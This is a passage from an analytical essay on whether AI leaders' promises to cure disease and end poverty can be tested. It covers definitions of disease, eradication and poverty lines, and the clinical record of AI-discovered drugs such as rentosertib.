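Most of the promises in these texts are to add something good to people's lives rather than to end evils such as disease and poverty. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that personal superintelligence would help people create things, have adventures, be better friends and become who they aspire to be. A year later he described an AI agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake together at weekends.

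Zuckerberg argues in Meta's 2026 letter that history has shown no single objective answer to what the best life is, so people should decide what matters in their own lives. His vision is therefore not a utopia in Popper's sense. Popper thought much the same about the best life, but he concluded that reformers should concentrate on relieving misery, while Zuckerberg wants to give everyone a powerful tool for pursuing happiness. A leader can therefore avoid describing an ideal society and still state a positive goal.

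The drawback is that this sort of promise is very hard to fail. Doctors can count cancer deaths, but there is no similar way to count the people who have become who they aspired to be. Meta can count its users, and it would be tempting to treat widespread use as proof that the product improves people's lives.

Suleyman writes that technology should help everyone to live happier, healthier lives, and that we should reject any technology that doesn't. Taken literally, this test is far stricter than Popper's rule, because hardly any technology has made everyone happier.

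His more useful idea is that a set of systems for specific problems, such as medical diagnosis, would be easier to control than one system that can do everything. If he is right, starting from a specific problem affects what a developer builds as well as what it says. But the first application on his list is very general: a companion that helps you learn, act, be productive and feel supported.

He also wrote that this kind of AI would support human roles rather than replace them. Three months later he said that AI would completely automate white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to Fortune (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second was about AI built by others.

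OpenAI's 2026 plan is more about the technology itself. Its three main goals are to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone a personal AGI, as TechRadar reported in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) None of these goals is to end an affliction such as disease or poverty. Altman and Pachocki open by describing how electricity spared people from hauling water and washing clothes by hand, but they use that example to explain what a general-purpose technology does, much as Altman used cancer to explain what computing power could do.

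This emphasis on general technology goes back to the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, but they named no disease. DeepMind's founders described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Anyone who joined either company because of these statements was agreeing to help build a very capable machine without knowing from them which problems it would tackle first.

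### What the dates refer to

Nearly all the dates Altman gives are for AI itself, not for what it will cure. In "The Intelligence Age" he said that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December 2032. By February 2026, according to Fortune, he thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, or around 2028.

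In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman expected systems that could reach novel insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that could do physical tasks to arrive in 2027. He speculated that people might begin colonising space around 2035, but he gave no date for the end of any disease. Under OpenAI's plan for 2026, AI systems should be doing a significant part of the company's research by March 2028, but the plan also gives no date for ending any disease.

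Outsiders can use these dates to check whether AI is progressing as fast as Altman expected, but not whether it is helping anyone. If superintelligence arrived on time in 2028 and cancer deaths kept falling at their usual slow pace, none of his dated predictions would have failed.

The Chan Zuckerberg goal did have a deadline, but 2100 is too distant for anyone now running Meta to be held to it. Replacing "this century" with "much sooner" makes the goal more ambitious but removes the only date. PPC Land found just one dated target in the 2026 letter, a commitment to restore more water than Meta uses by 2030. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant clean energy before 2040, and Hassabis's decade for disease would end in about 2035. Apart from Amodei's forecasts, these are the most useful dates in the set, because both concern something people outside the industry would notice.

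### Who disclaims utopia?

Hassabis and Altman don't share Amodei's worries about grandiosity and science fiction. Hassabis told *Wired* that if everything goes well, we should enter an era of radical abundance and eventually travel to the stars. He hedged only about whether we will get there.

Meta went further in July 2026 with an advertisement that included the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers", which Axios quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). The line suggests that Meta isn't afraid of sounding utopian. Zuckerberg's remark that there is no single best life is a philosophical objection to prescribing one way to live, but it doesn't make his expectations any more modest.

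Suleyman is closer to Amodei. He rejects the choice between "boom and doom" and says he doesn't know of anyone with a reassuring answer to how we will keep superintelligence safe. But he thinks technologists should do a better job of imagining a future that most people want to live in. The future he imagines includes a "perfect and cheap" AI companion for everyone who wants one.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman plays down how strange the future will feel, though he doesn't disclaim utopia. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, but he admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He thinks society probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once, and that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades. This gradualism puts him nearer to Popper than Amodei is. But Altman also suggests that AI might soon do a decade's worth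 of research in a month, and at that speed people might not have time to notice mistakes.

In 2026 Altman began openly criticizing promises like his own. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) sets his ten-gigawatt remark beside an interview in which he mocked the offer of cures and cheap goods in exchange for people's power over the future. In Cheeky Pint's transcript of an October conversation, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he admits to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that the field hasn't done a great job of explaining why AI's potential downsides are worth it. People hear that a model may cure cancer someday and make things cheaper, he said, but also that they will have no job and no control over their future. Altman worries that even a cure for cancer may sound like too little,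 whereas Amodei worried that talk of AI's benefits would sound too grand.

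## Are disease and poverty definite enough to serve as a test?

A promise to end disease or poverty works as a standard only if people can tell whether anyone has kept it. For a single cancer this is fairly easy, because doctors record who dies of it. Altman and Zuckerberg have both written about curing all diseases, and Musk has said that AI will eliminate poverty. These broader promises are harder to check, because someone has to decide which conditions are diseases and which people are poor.

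### What counts as a disease?

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse argued that biology can settle the matter without any judgment about what is good for people. His definition has four steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning people of the same sex and age group.
2. Find the normal functions of each part of the body. These are the contributions it typically makes, within that class, to survival and reproduction.
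3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these functions below typical efficiency.

On Boorse's account, haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but being unable to regrow a lost arm isn't one because no human can do it. How bad a condition is for the person doesn't determine whether it is a disease. Boorse points out that being short may spoil someone's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. He also thinks that calling something a disease leaves open whether anyone should treat it.

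Because Boorse compares old people with other old people, his definition counts most ordinary ageing as healthy. By that definition, doubling the human lifespan, as Amodei forecasts, would go well beyond curing disease. Boorse admits that his definition has trouble with conditions nearly everyone gets, such as thickening arteries after a certain age.

He also concedes that people have to choose, by convention, how far below average a function must fall before it counts as diseased. He thinks the choice rarely matters, since most diseases are unusual by any reasonable standard. It does matter for high blood pressure, where doctors divide a continuous range of readings into normal and abnormal.

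Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, makes a more damaging objection. If heavy drinkers had their own reference class, a ruined liver would be typical of the class and therefore healthy. Boorse needs to rule out such classes, but Kingma argues that no biological fact does so. She imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Homosexuality is healthy under the rival theory but a disease under Boorse's, though he denies that this makes it bad. We can't choose between the theories without already having a view on whether homosexuality is a disease.

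Kingma seems right that Boorse has not kept values out of his definition of disease. But a test of AI's benefits only needs a definition that people accept, even if it depends on values, and hardly anyone would accept a reference class on which lung cancer counted as healthy.

Other philosophers and many social scientists think that what counts as a disease depends mainly on our values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* explains, constructivists think we first disapprove of a condition and then look for a bodily process to blame. Some ugly episodes in the history of medicine support their view. For example, a nineteenth-century American physician gave the name "drapetomania" to the supposed disease that made slaves run away. Constructivists have more trouble explaining why we don't call every disadvantage a disease, since we think people are worse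 off for being ugly or poor without thinking they are ill.

The psychologist Jerome Wakefield combined the two approaches by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. In his view, a person has a disorder when some mechanism in them fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure harms them by the standards of their culture.

### Three hard cases

Boorse and Wakefield agree about cancer, malaria and Alzheimer's disease. Short stature, mild anxiety and autism are harder.

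Doctors diagnose idiopathic short stature in children who are much shorter than average for no known medical reason. Boorse would call most of these children healthy, since he treats height as normal variation unless it depresses some function. Wakefield would want evidence of a dysfunction, but doctors make this diagnosis only when they have found none. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for such children in 2003. The European Medicines Agency refused in 2007, and its experts described the children as "normal in terms of health, but abnormal in terms of height".

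Murano (2020), in *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*, compared the two agencies' reasoning. They mostly agreed about the hormone's effects. It added about 7 cm to a child's adult height, and neither had evidence that it improved the children's quality of life. The FDA thought that shortness was a disadvantage whatever its cause, and that it was unfair to deny these children a drug that other short children already received. The EMA thought that a modest gain in height didn't justify giving healthy children years of treatment with uncertain long-term risks.

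Another problem is that short stature is usually defined relative to the average. The cut-off is two standard deviations below it, so if heights follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of children always count as short. A drug that made every child 7 cm taller would raise the average by the same amount, and just as many children would be "short" as before. A promise to end short stature could be kept only if the cut-off stayed at a height measured before the treatment began.

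Mild anxiety is a simpler case. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder?*, note that brief anxiety about a possible job loss is generally considered an appropriate response. It is unpleasant and a clinician may help, but it isn't a dysfunction. Boorse set mental health aside in his 1977 paper, but he would presumably say the same of an anxiety mechanism that responds to threats in the typical way. A pill that removed this anxiety might sell very well, but it wouldn't be curing a disease.

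The definition of a disease can also change. When American psychiatrists revised their diagnostic manual in 2013, they removed a rule that had kept many recently bereaved people from receiving a diagnosis of major depression. Critics thought this turned grief into an illness, while supporters wanted bereaved people who were also depressed to get treatment. The number of people who qualified for the diagnosis could rise without anyone's mood getting worse. Anyone checking Amodei's forecast that AI will cure most mental illness would have to use the same criteria before and after.

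Even people who share a definition of disease disagree about autism. On Boorse's approach, autism is a disease if it lowers a typical psychological function, whether or not it does any harm. Wakefield, with David Wasserman and Jordan Conrad, concluded that severe autism is a disorder but that high-functioning autism probably isn't. Bošnjak (2023), in *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?*, replies that high-functioning autistic people differ too much from each other for any general verdict. He would assess each person against a list of basic capacities, such as communication and taking responsibility for oneself. That may be the right way to treat patients, but it means a count of autistic people can't measure how much illness there is.

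### Are some afflictions ways of living?

Some disability scholars think the word "affliction" is itself a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes holds that a disability is a "mere difference", like a person's sex or race, and not bad in itself, though it may still make someone worse off because of how society treats them. A wheelchair user can't enter a building that has stairs and no ramp, for example, but the owner could solve that problem without changing anyone's body. Hughes's *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?* describes a similar argument by advocates of neurodiversity, who say that autism is a valuable part of human variation and not intrinsically harmful. Many deaf people regard deafness as a cultural identity with its own language, so they may hear a promise to end deafness as a threat to their community.

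The usual reply is that society doesn't cause all of the harm. Bošnjak, following Wakefield and his co-authors, compares autism with aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. Aphasia harms people mainly in their dealings with others, but tolerance would not restore their ability to talk. Severe autism can likewise prevent someone from communicating or forming attachments in any society. A condition can also be part of someone's identity and still be a disorder. Bošnjak argues that if deaf people freely chose a cure, offering it would not be intrinsically wrong, even if the deaf community eventually disappeared.

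This is a good reply for adults who can choose. It doesn't cover embryo screening, which Amodei expects to prevent most genetic disease, because the person who would have had the condition never gets to choose. It also doesn't settle who should speak for people who can't speak for themselves. Popper relied on sufferers to describe their own misery, but many people with the most severe autism don't speak, and the autistic people who write essays about neurodiversity may have very different lives from theirs.

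This suggests that a developer should name the conditions it wants to end and, for contested ones, count the people who wanted treatment and got it rather than the people who still have the condition. It doesn't cast doubt on a promise to cure cancer.

### What would it mean to end a disease?

Public health specialists have precise words for different degrees of success. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out the definitions that a workshop agreed on in 1997:

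- Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level, and continuing the measures that keep it there.
- Elimination means reducing new cases to zero in one area, again with continuing measures. The workshop distinguished eliminating a disease, such as tetanus in newborn babies, from eliminating the infection behind it, as with measles.
- Eradication means reducing an infection to zero permanently and worldwide, so that the measures can stop.

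Smallpox is the standard example of eradication. The World Health Assembly, where governments set the policy of the World Health Organization (WHO), committed itself to eradicating the disease in 1959 and began a much more intensive campaign in 1967. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025), most experts require three things for eradication: an effective way to interrupt transmission, good enough diagnostic tools and an infection with no source other than humans. Smallpox was a good candidate because it had a vaccine, a distinctive rash and no animal host.

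The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Health workers kept searching for two more years, because a lack of reported cases might only have meant that nobody was looking. Passport Health's *What's the Difference Between Eradication and Elimination?* (2019) recounts that an independent commission certified the eradication in December 1979 and the WHO announced the end of smallpox in 1980. Countries could then stop routine vaccination. So the campaign had a goal it could fail to meet, a way to check whether it had failed, and judges from outside the campaign.

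Few diseases could be eradicated. Dowdle reports that a task force evaluated more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and judged only six to be eradicable. Earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws had failed. Influenza also infects animals, and the bacteria that cause tetanus live in soil, so both can survive outside people.

Cancer mostly isn't infectious, so eradication in this sense doesn't apply to it. The 95% fall in cancer deaths and cases that Amodei forecasts would count as control, not elimination. Control on that scale would be one of medicine's greatest achievements, but it would depend on patients' continued access to treatment.

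Even experts use terms that leave some discretion over what counts as success. In 1997 the WHO listed leprosy as a candidate for elimination "as a public health problem", a phrase that allows officials to declare success while some people still catch the disease. A developer that promised to make cancer "no longer a major problem" would have the same discretion unless it set a numerical target.

### Who counts as poor?

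The best-known measure of extreme poverty is the World Bank's international poverty line. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains how the bank sets it. The bank collects national poverty lines and converts them into international dollars, a notional currency that adjusts for price differences between countries. It then takes the median line among low-income countries. In 2025, the median for the 23 countries with data was $3.04 a day, which the bank rounded to $3. To find out how many people live below the line, it uses household surveys of what people earn or consume.

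The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the line from $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices, to $3.00, in 2021 prices. Keeping the same purchasing power would have raised it by only 11%, to about $2.38. It rose by 40%, mainly because several poor countries had raised their own poverty lines after improving their surveys.

The update raised the estimate of how many people lived in extreme poverty in 2024 by 125 million, from about 692 million to 817 million. Better data, especially from India, showed that the poorest people had higher incomes than statisticians had thought. If the poverty line had only been adjusted for inflation, these data would have cut the estimate by roughly 150 million, to 540 million. But the update raised the line by more than inflation, which added about 277 million people.

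The effect can be large in a single country. Pakistan's extreme poverty rate rose from 4.9% to 16.5%, according to ProPakistani's *44.7% Pakistanis Living Below Poverty Line* (2025). Both figures come from the same 2018–19 survey, the Associated Press of Pakistan reported. If a developer had promised in May 2025 to halve extreme poverty in Pakistan, the task would have become more than three times as large in June.

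The World Bank has good reason to update its poverty line so that it reflects what poor countries mean by poverty. Someone testing a promise to end poverty has a different purpose and should use the same line, in constant prices, throughout.

The choice of line also affects what "lifting billions of people out of poverty" could mean. Amodei uses that phrase, but fewer than one billion people live on less than $3 a day, so he must have a higher line in mind, though he doesn't name one. Britain's poverty line is close to $30 a day, and about 80% of the world's population lives below that.

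Counting the people below a poverty line also misses gains that don't lift them over it. Someone whose income rises from $2.95 to $3.05 leaves poverty, while someone who goes from $1 to $2.90 doesn't, even though the second person gained far more. Economists can reduce this problem by also measuring the poverty gap, which is how far below the line people are on average.

Rich countries often measure relative poverty instead, commonly with a threshold of 60% of the median income. If AI doubled everyone's income, the threshold would also double and relative poverty would stay the same. People who care about exclusion from ordinary social life have reason to use this measure, but it tracks inequality in the lower half of a society rather than hunger. A developer could therefore help end extreme poverty without changing relative poverty.

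The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that poverty is a lack of capabilities rather than a lack of income. Capabilities are the real opportunities people have to do and be what they have reason to value, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame. Money helps, but people differ in what they can do with it. A disabled person may need a higher income than their neighbour just to get around, so two people above the same income line may not be equally free of poverty. Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities because he thought each society should debate its own. His idea is therefore more useful for showing what an income line misses than for deciding whether someone has met a target.

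The United Nations Development Programme and researchers at Oxford publish the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which measures poverty using ten indicators of health, education and living standards, including child deaths, years of schooling and clean water. A person counts as poor if their deprivations make up at least a third of the total weight. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations they suffer. If 30% of people are poor and suffer half of the deprivations on average, the index is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If that average falls to 40%, the index falls to 0.12, even if nobody has left poverty.

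This index could pick up benefits that an income line would miss. If AI helped produce a better malaria vaccine, fewer poor children would die, even in families that still lived on $2.50 a day. But the index's weights are a choice that people can reasonably dispute. Amodei's forecasts for poor countries are mainly about economic growth, so a fixed income line is the natural test of them. The index would help show whether higher incomes were improving people's lives.

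### How far does agreement go?

Popper thought that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals. This seems true of the worst evils, since almost nobody defends smallpox or starvation, but he was probably too optimistic about lesser ones. The FDA and the EMA, for example, read similar evidence and couldn't agree on whether short stature was something to treat.

People can agree that a disease is terrible and still disagree about whether to try to eradicate it and who should pay. Dowdle notes that health budgets are limited, so money for eradicating one disease may come from care for other diseases. Poor countries may have more urgent problems and regard a campaign as "donor driven."

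Poverty leaves even more room for dispute. Popper wanted to guarantee a minimum income, which taxpayers would have to fund. Musk expects robots to make everyone rich, which requires people to trust whoever owns the robots. Amodei hopes AI will help improve economic policy, and governments would have to decide how much of its advice to take. Someone could accept the $3 line and still object strongly to any of these plans. People also disagree about methods in medicine, such as embryo screening, and about how much evidence regulators should require before approving a drug.

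Popper could fairly reply that disagreements about how to fight disease and poverty are easier to manage than a clash between two utopias, since people who disagree about a tax, for example, can settle on a lower rate. Still, the public's hatred of cancer doesn't mean that people have approved a developer's way of fighting it, or the developer's right to choose that way.

### What a usable promise would specify

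Outsiders could check a promise to cure a disease or end poverty if it named an indicator, a baseline, a date and a population, and explained how to work out AI's share of the credit.

| | Cancer | Extreme poverty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | Share of people living on less than $3 a day, in 2021 prices |
| Baseline | The rate in a stated year, and the trend before it | The rate in a stated year, and forecasts made at that time |
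| Date | A calendar year | A calendar year |
| Population | The world, with separate results for poor countries | Everyone in a stated list of countries |
| AI's share | The fall beyond what would have happened without AI | The fall beyond what would have happened without AI |

The adjustment for age matters because older people get more cancer. Without the adjustment, a cure for heart disease could make cancer look worse by letting more people live long enough to develop it.

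The deadline has to be a calendar date. Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and people may disagree for years about whether it has. If the developer decides, it can put off the deadline by saying that the latest model isn't powerful enough. A developer that doesn't know when powerful AI will arrive could let an outside panel decide when the period begins.

If a goal names the population it covers, success in rich countries can't be mistaken for success everywhere. Cancer death rates have fallen in the United States but risen in lower-middle-income countries, so American figures alone would make a promise to reduce cancer deaths worldwide look closer to being met than it is.

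The hardest part is deciding how much of an improvement to credit to AI. If the US cancer death rate kept falling at its average pace since the early 1990s, it would be about 12% lower in ten years. If it fell by 30% instead, the other 18 percentage points would need explaining. Some of that might come from drugs that researchers found without AI, or from screening more people. There also isn't always a correct way to divide the credit for a single drug. If the drug needed both an AI model to propose the molecule and a hospital to test it, then each was necessary for every life saved.

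A more useful question is what AI changed. Suppose a drug reaches patients in 2032 with AI's help, and would otherwise have reached them in 2037. AI then deserves credit for the extra lives the drug saves during those five years, but not for everyone it ever saves. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century is also about how much sooner discoveries will come. The 2037 date can only be an estimate, and a developer with a success to advertise will be tempted to choose a late one. Independent researchers should therefore publish forecasts of progress without AI before the results come in.

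## How much has AI done so far against disease and poverty?

AI has helped researchers design molecules faster, find a new use for an old drug and detect more breast cancers. No regulator has yet approved a drug that AI designed, and global poverty figures show no sign that AI has reduced poverty. The five to ten years in Amodei's 2024 forecast begin only when powerful AI arrives, so this record can't refute it. The record does show which steps towards a cure AI has shortened and which still take as long as before.

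### How a drug reaches patients

Work on a new drug usually begins with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. This preclinical work typically takes three to five years, according to a 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

If the results look good enough, the company tests the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 measures the benefit in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

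The figures for trials and review in this table come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group.

| Stage | Usual length | Share of drugs that pass | What AI has changed so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preclinical work | 3 to 5 years | No reliable figure | About 18 months in the best-known case |
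| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | No shorter, but more drugs may pass |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Too early to tell |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | No clear change |

Multiplying the four percentages gives about 8%, so roughly one in thirteen drugs that enter trials reaches the market. The whole process takes 13.5 to 15.5 years, and trials and review account for 10.5 of those years. Cutting preclinical work to 18 months therefore saves between a tenth and a quarter of the total. Shrivastav reports that Hassabis has argued AI could reduce drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks. Even if he is right, a new drug would still spend about ten years in trials and review at the usual pace.

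AI could make a bigger difference by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) describes 40% as about the usual success rate for phase 2 and mentions two prominent failures, a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI.

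These are small numbers, but the pattern makes sense. A drug can pass phase 1 if it is safe and the body absorbs it well, which depends largely on the molecule. To pass phase 2, it also has to act on something that drives the disease, and biologists are often wrong about that. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 88% and changed nothing else, about 13% of drugs would succeed instead of 8%. Patients would get more new drugs but wait just as long for each one.

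Shrivastav reports that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said the company had evaluated about 50 AI firms on analysing 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. That is a demanding standard, since AI that fails to meet it may still help a chemist find a good drug sooner.

### Rentosertib

The best-documented example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason and gradually stop working. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI system to search data on diseased tissue for a drug target, and chose the enzyme TNIK. It used another to generate molecules to block it.

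*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico's researchers took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for trials. They then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The preclinical work reportedly cost Insilico about $150,000 out of pocket, but a review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that both the cost and the 18-month figure came from the industry.

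Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to take 30 mg of rentosertib once a day (18 people), 30 mg twice a day (18), 60 mg once a day (18) or a placebo (17) for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. In the three rentosertib groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% of those on placebo.

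The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to a patient at about 80 ml. No existing therapy reverses IPF, so a lasting improvement of this size would be very good news.

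The evidence for one is still weak. The groups differed by about 119 ml, but combining their two intervals gives a range from just below zero to roughly 240 ml, so chance could explain the difference. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the 98.4 ml a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that figure is the patients' change from their own starting point.

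Buntz also reports that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on 60 mg a day completed the treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. Across the trial, seven people stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for IPF. If the people who stopped were doing worse than those who stayed, the average could overstate the drug's benefit, depending on how the researchers handled the missing measurements. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, acknowledged in Insilico Medicine's announcement that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

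Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a larger, phase 3 trial. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks and compare how fast their forced vital capacity declines on the drug and on placebo, according to McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*. The company has also planned a phase 2a trial of 60 patients in the United States, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The US trial matters because all the patients so far have been residents of China.

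Even if all 320 patients had started on the first day, they would not finish until September 2027. Recruitment usually takes many months, so results are more likely in 2028, with a regulator's decision perhaps a year later. Insilico took 18 months to find and design the molecule and chose it as its candidate in early 2021, so development will have taken about eight more years if everything goes well.

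McTiernan reports that Boehringer Ingelheim won US approval for another new IPF drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. Rentosertib acts by a different mechanism, so it may still help patients whom the other drugs don't. But crediting AI with progress against IPF will require comparing rentosertib with nerandomilast as well as with a placebo.

### Is any AI-designed drug on sale?

In 2025, Insilico's researchers wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had passed clinical testing. The company describes its phase 3 trial as the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI.

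The first approval could come in March 2027, depending on what counts as AI. The FDA should decide by the middle of that month on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). After 16 weeks in a trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on a rival pill, Sotyktu.

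Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with software that relies heavily on simulating the physics of molecules. Some people in the industry call the drug AI-designed, but pharmaphorum doesn't. Sotyktu acts on the same target, so biologists already knew that blocking it could help. Approval would be good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

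AI has helped researchers find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, Richardson and colleagues used BenevolentAI's software to search for approved medicines that might help against COVID, and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, in *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. Marconi and colleagues (2021) tested it in COV-BARRIER, a randomised trial of 1,525 hospital patients. After 28 days, 8% of the patients on baricitinib had died, compared with 13% of those on placebo, though the drug had no clear effect on the trial's main measure, whether patients got worse. The FDA allowed emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval in May 2022.

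Baricitinib moved so quickly partly because doctors already knew a safe dose and factories already made it. Thousands of people were also falling seriously ill at once, so researchers could recruit patients and see results within weeks. Few other diseases offer all of these advantages.

Some of the best evidence that AI helps patients comes from breast cancer screening rather than drugs. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Earlier detection should save lives, though some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The software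 only reads breast scans and was not made by a frontier AI developer.

### What Isomorphic Labs and Anthropic have found

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021, to turn AlphaFold's success with proteins into medicines. The company has not yet tested a drug on a person, though it had raised $7.7 billion by November 2026. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reported that its two latest funding rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year.

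In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) cited positive preclinical results for cancer and immune diseases, and said the money would help take its first programmes towards trials. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) pointed out that the company didn't publish the data, name the first candidate or give a date for testing it on people. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year.

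The delay doesn't mean the technology has failed. MoveTheNeedle.news describes a test in which the company's software predicted how small molecules would sit on proteins. In the hardest cases, which least resembled the training data, it was right about half the time, twice as often as AlphaFold 3, the latest version of the protein system. Chemists who know where a molecule will sit and how tightly it will bind can make and test fewer bad ones, but they still don't know whether binding to that protein will help a patient.

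The founder's letter in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes discoveries in basic biology made with Claude. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes one example from the filing, a molecular machine that might one day become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The filing also says that AI could "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.

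Researchers found a system of enzymes by having about 950 AI agents search a huge database of DNA, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The agents noticed a repeating pattern similar to the one that led scientists to CRISPR. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists had given only high-level direction and that nobody yet knew what the system did. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the find had become controversial within weeks.

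It is impressive that an AI found the pattern with so little help. But CRISPR's history suggests that it can take decades to get from a pattern to a medicine. Scientists took 25 years to turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, and regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, a treatment for sickle cell disease, 11 years after that, in late 2023. AI might have greatly shortened the first 25 years without changing the next 11.

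### Why some supporters of AI doubt the timetable

Many scientists objected after Amodei told investors in November 2026 that four diseases could be relics of the past in less than a decade. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects some of their replies. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, picked replies that agreed with him. The most interesting ones come from people who expect AI to do a lot for medicine.

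The cardiologist Eric Topol said he was "very optimistic about the impact of AI for improving health" but that curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said he was excited about AI but expected steady, incremental progress. Lilly has paid Isomorphic to help it find drugs, so he is unlikely to be hostile to AI drug design.

The first of Ricks's two reasons is that biologists know too little. He described the map of biology as "still largely a blank page". Rich Law, another critic, said that data exist for less than 1% of biology. That figure isn't a measurement, because it is hard to say what all of biology would amount to, but the lack of data is real.

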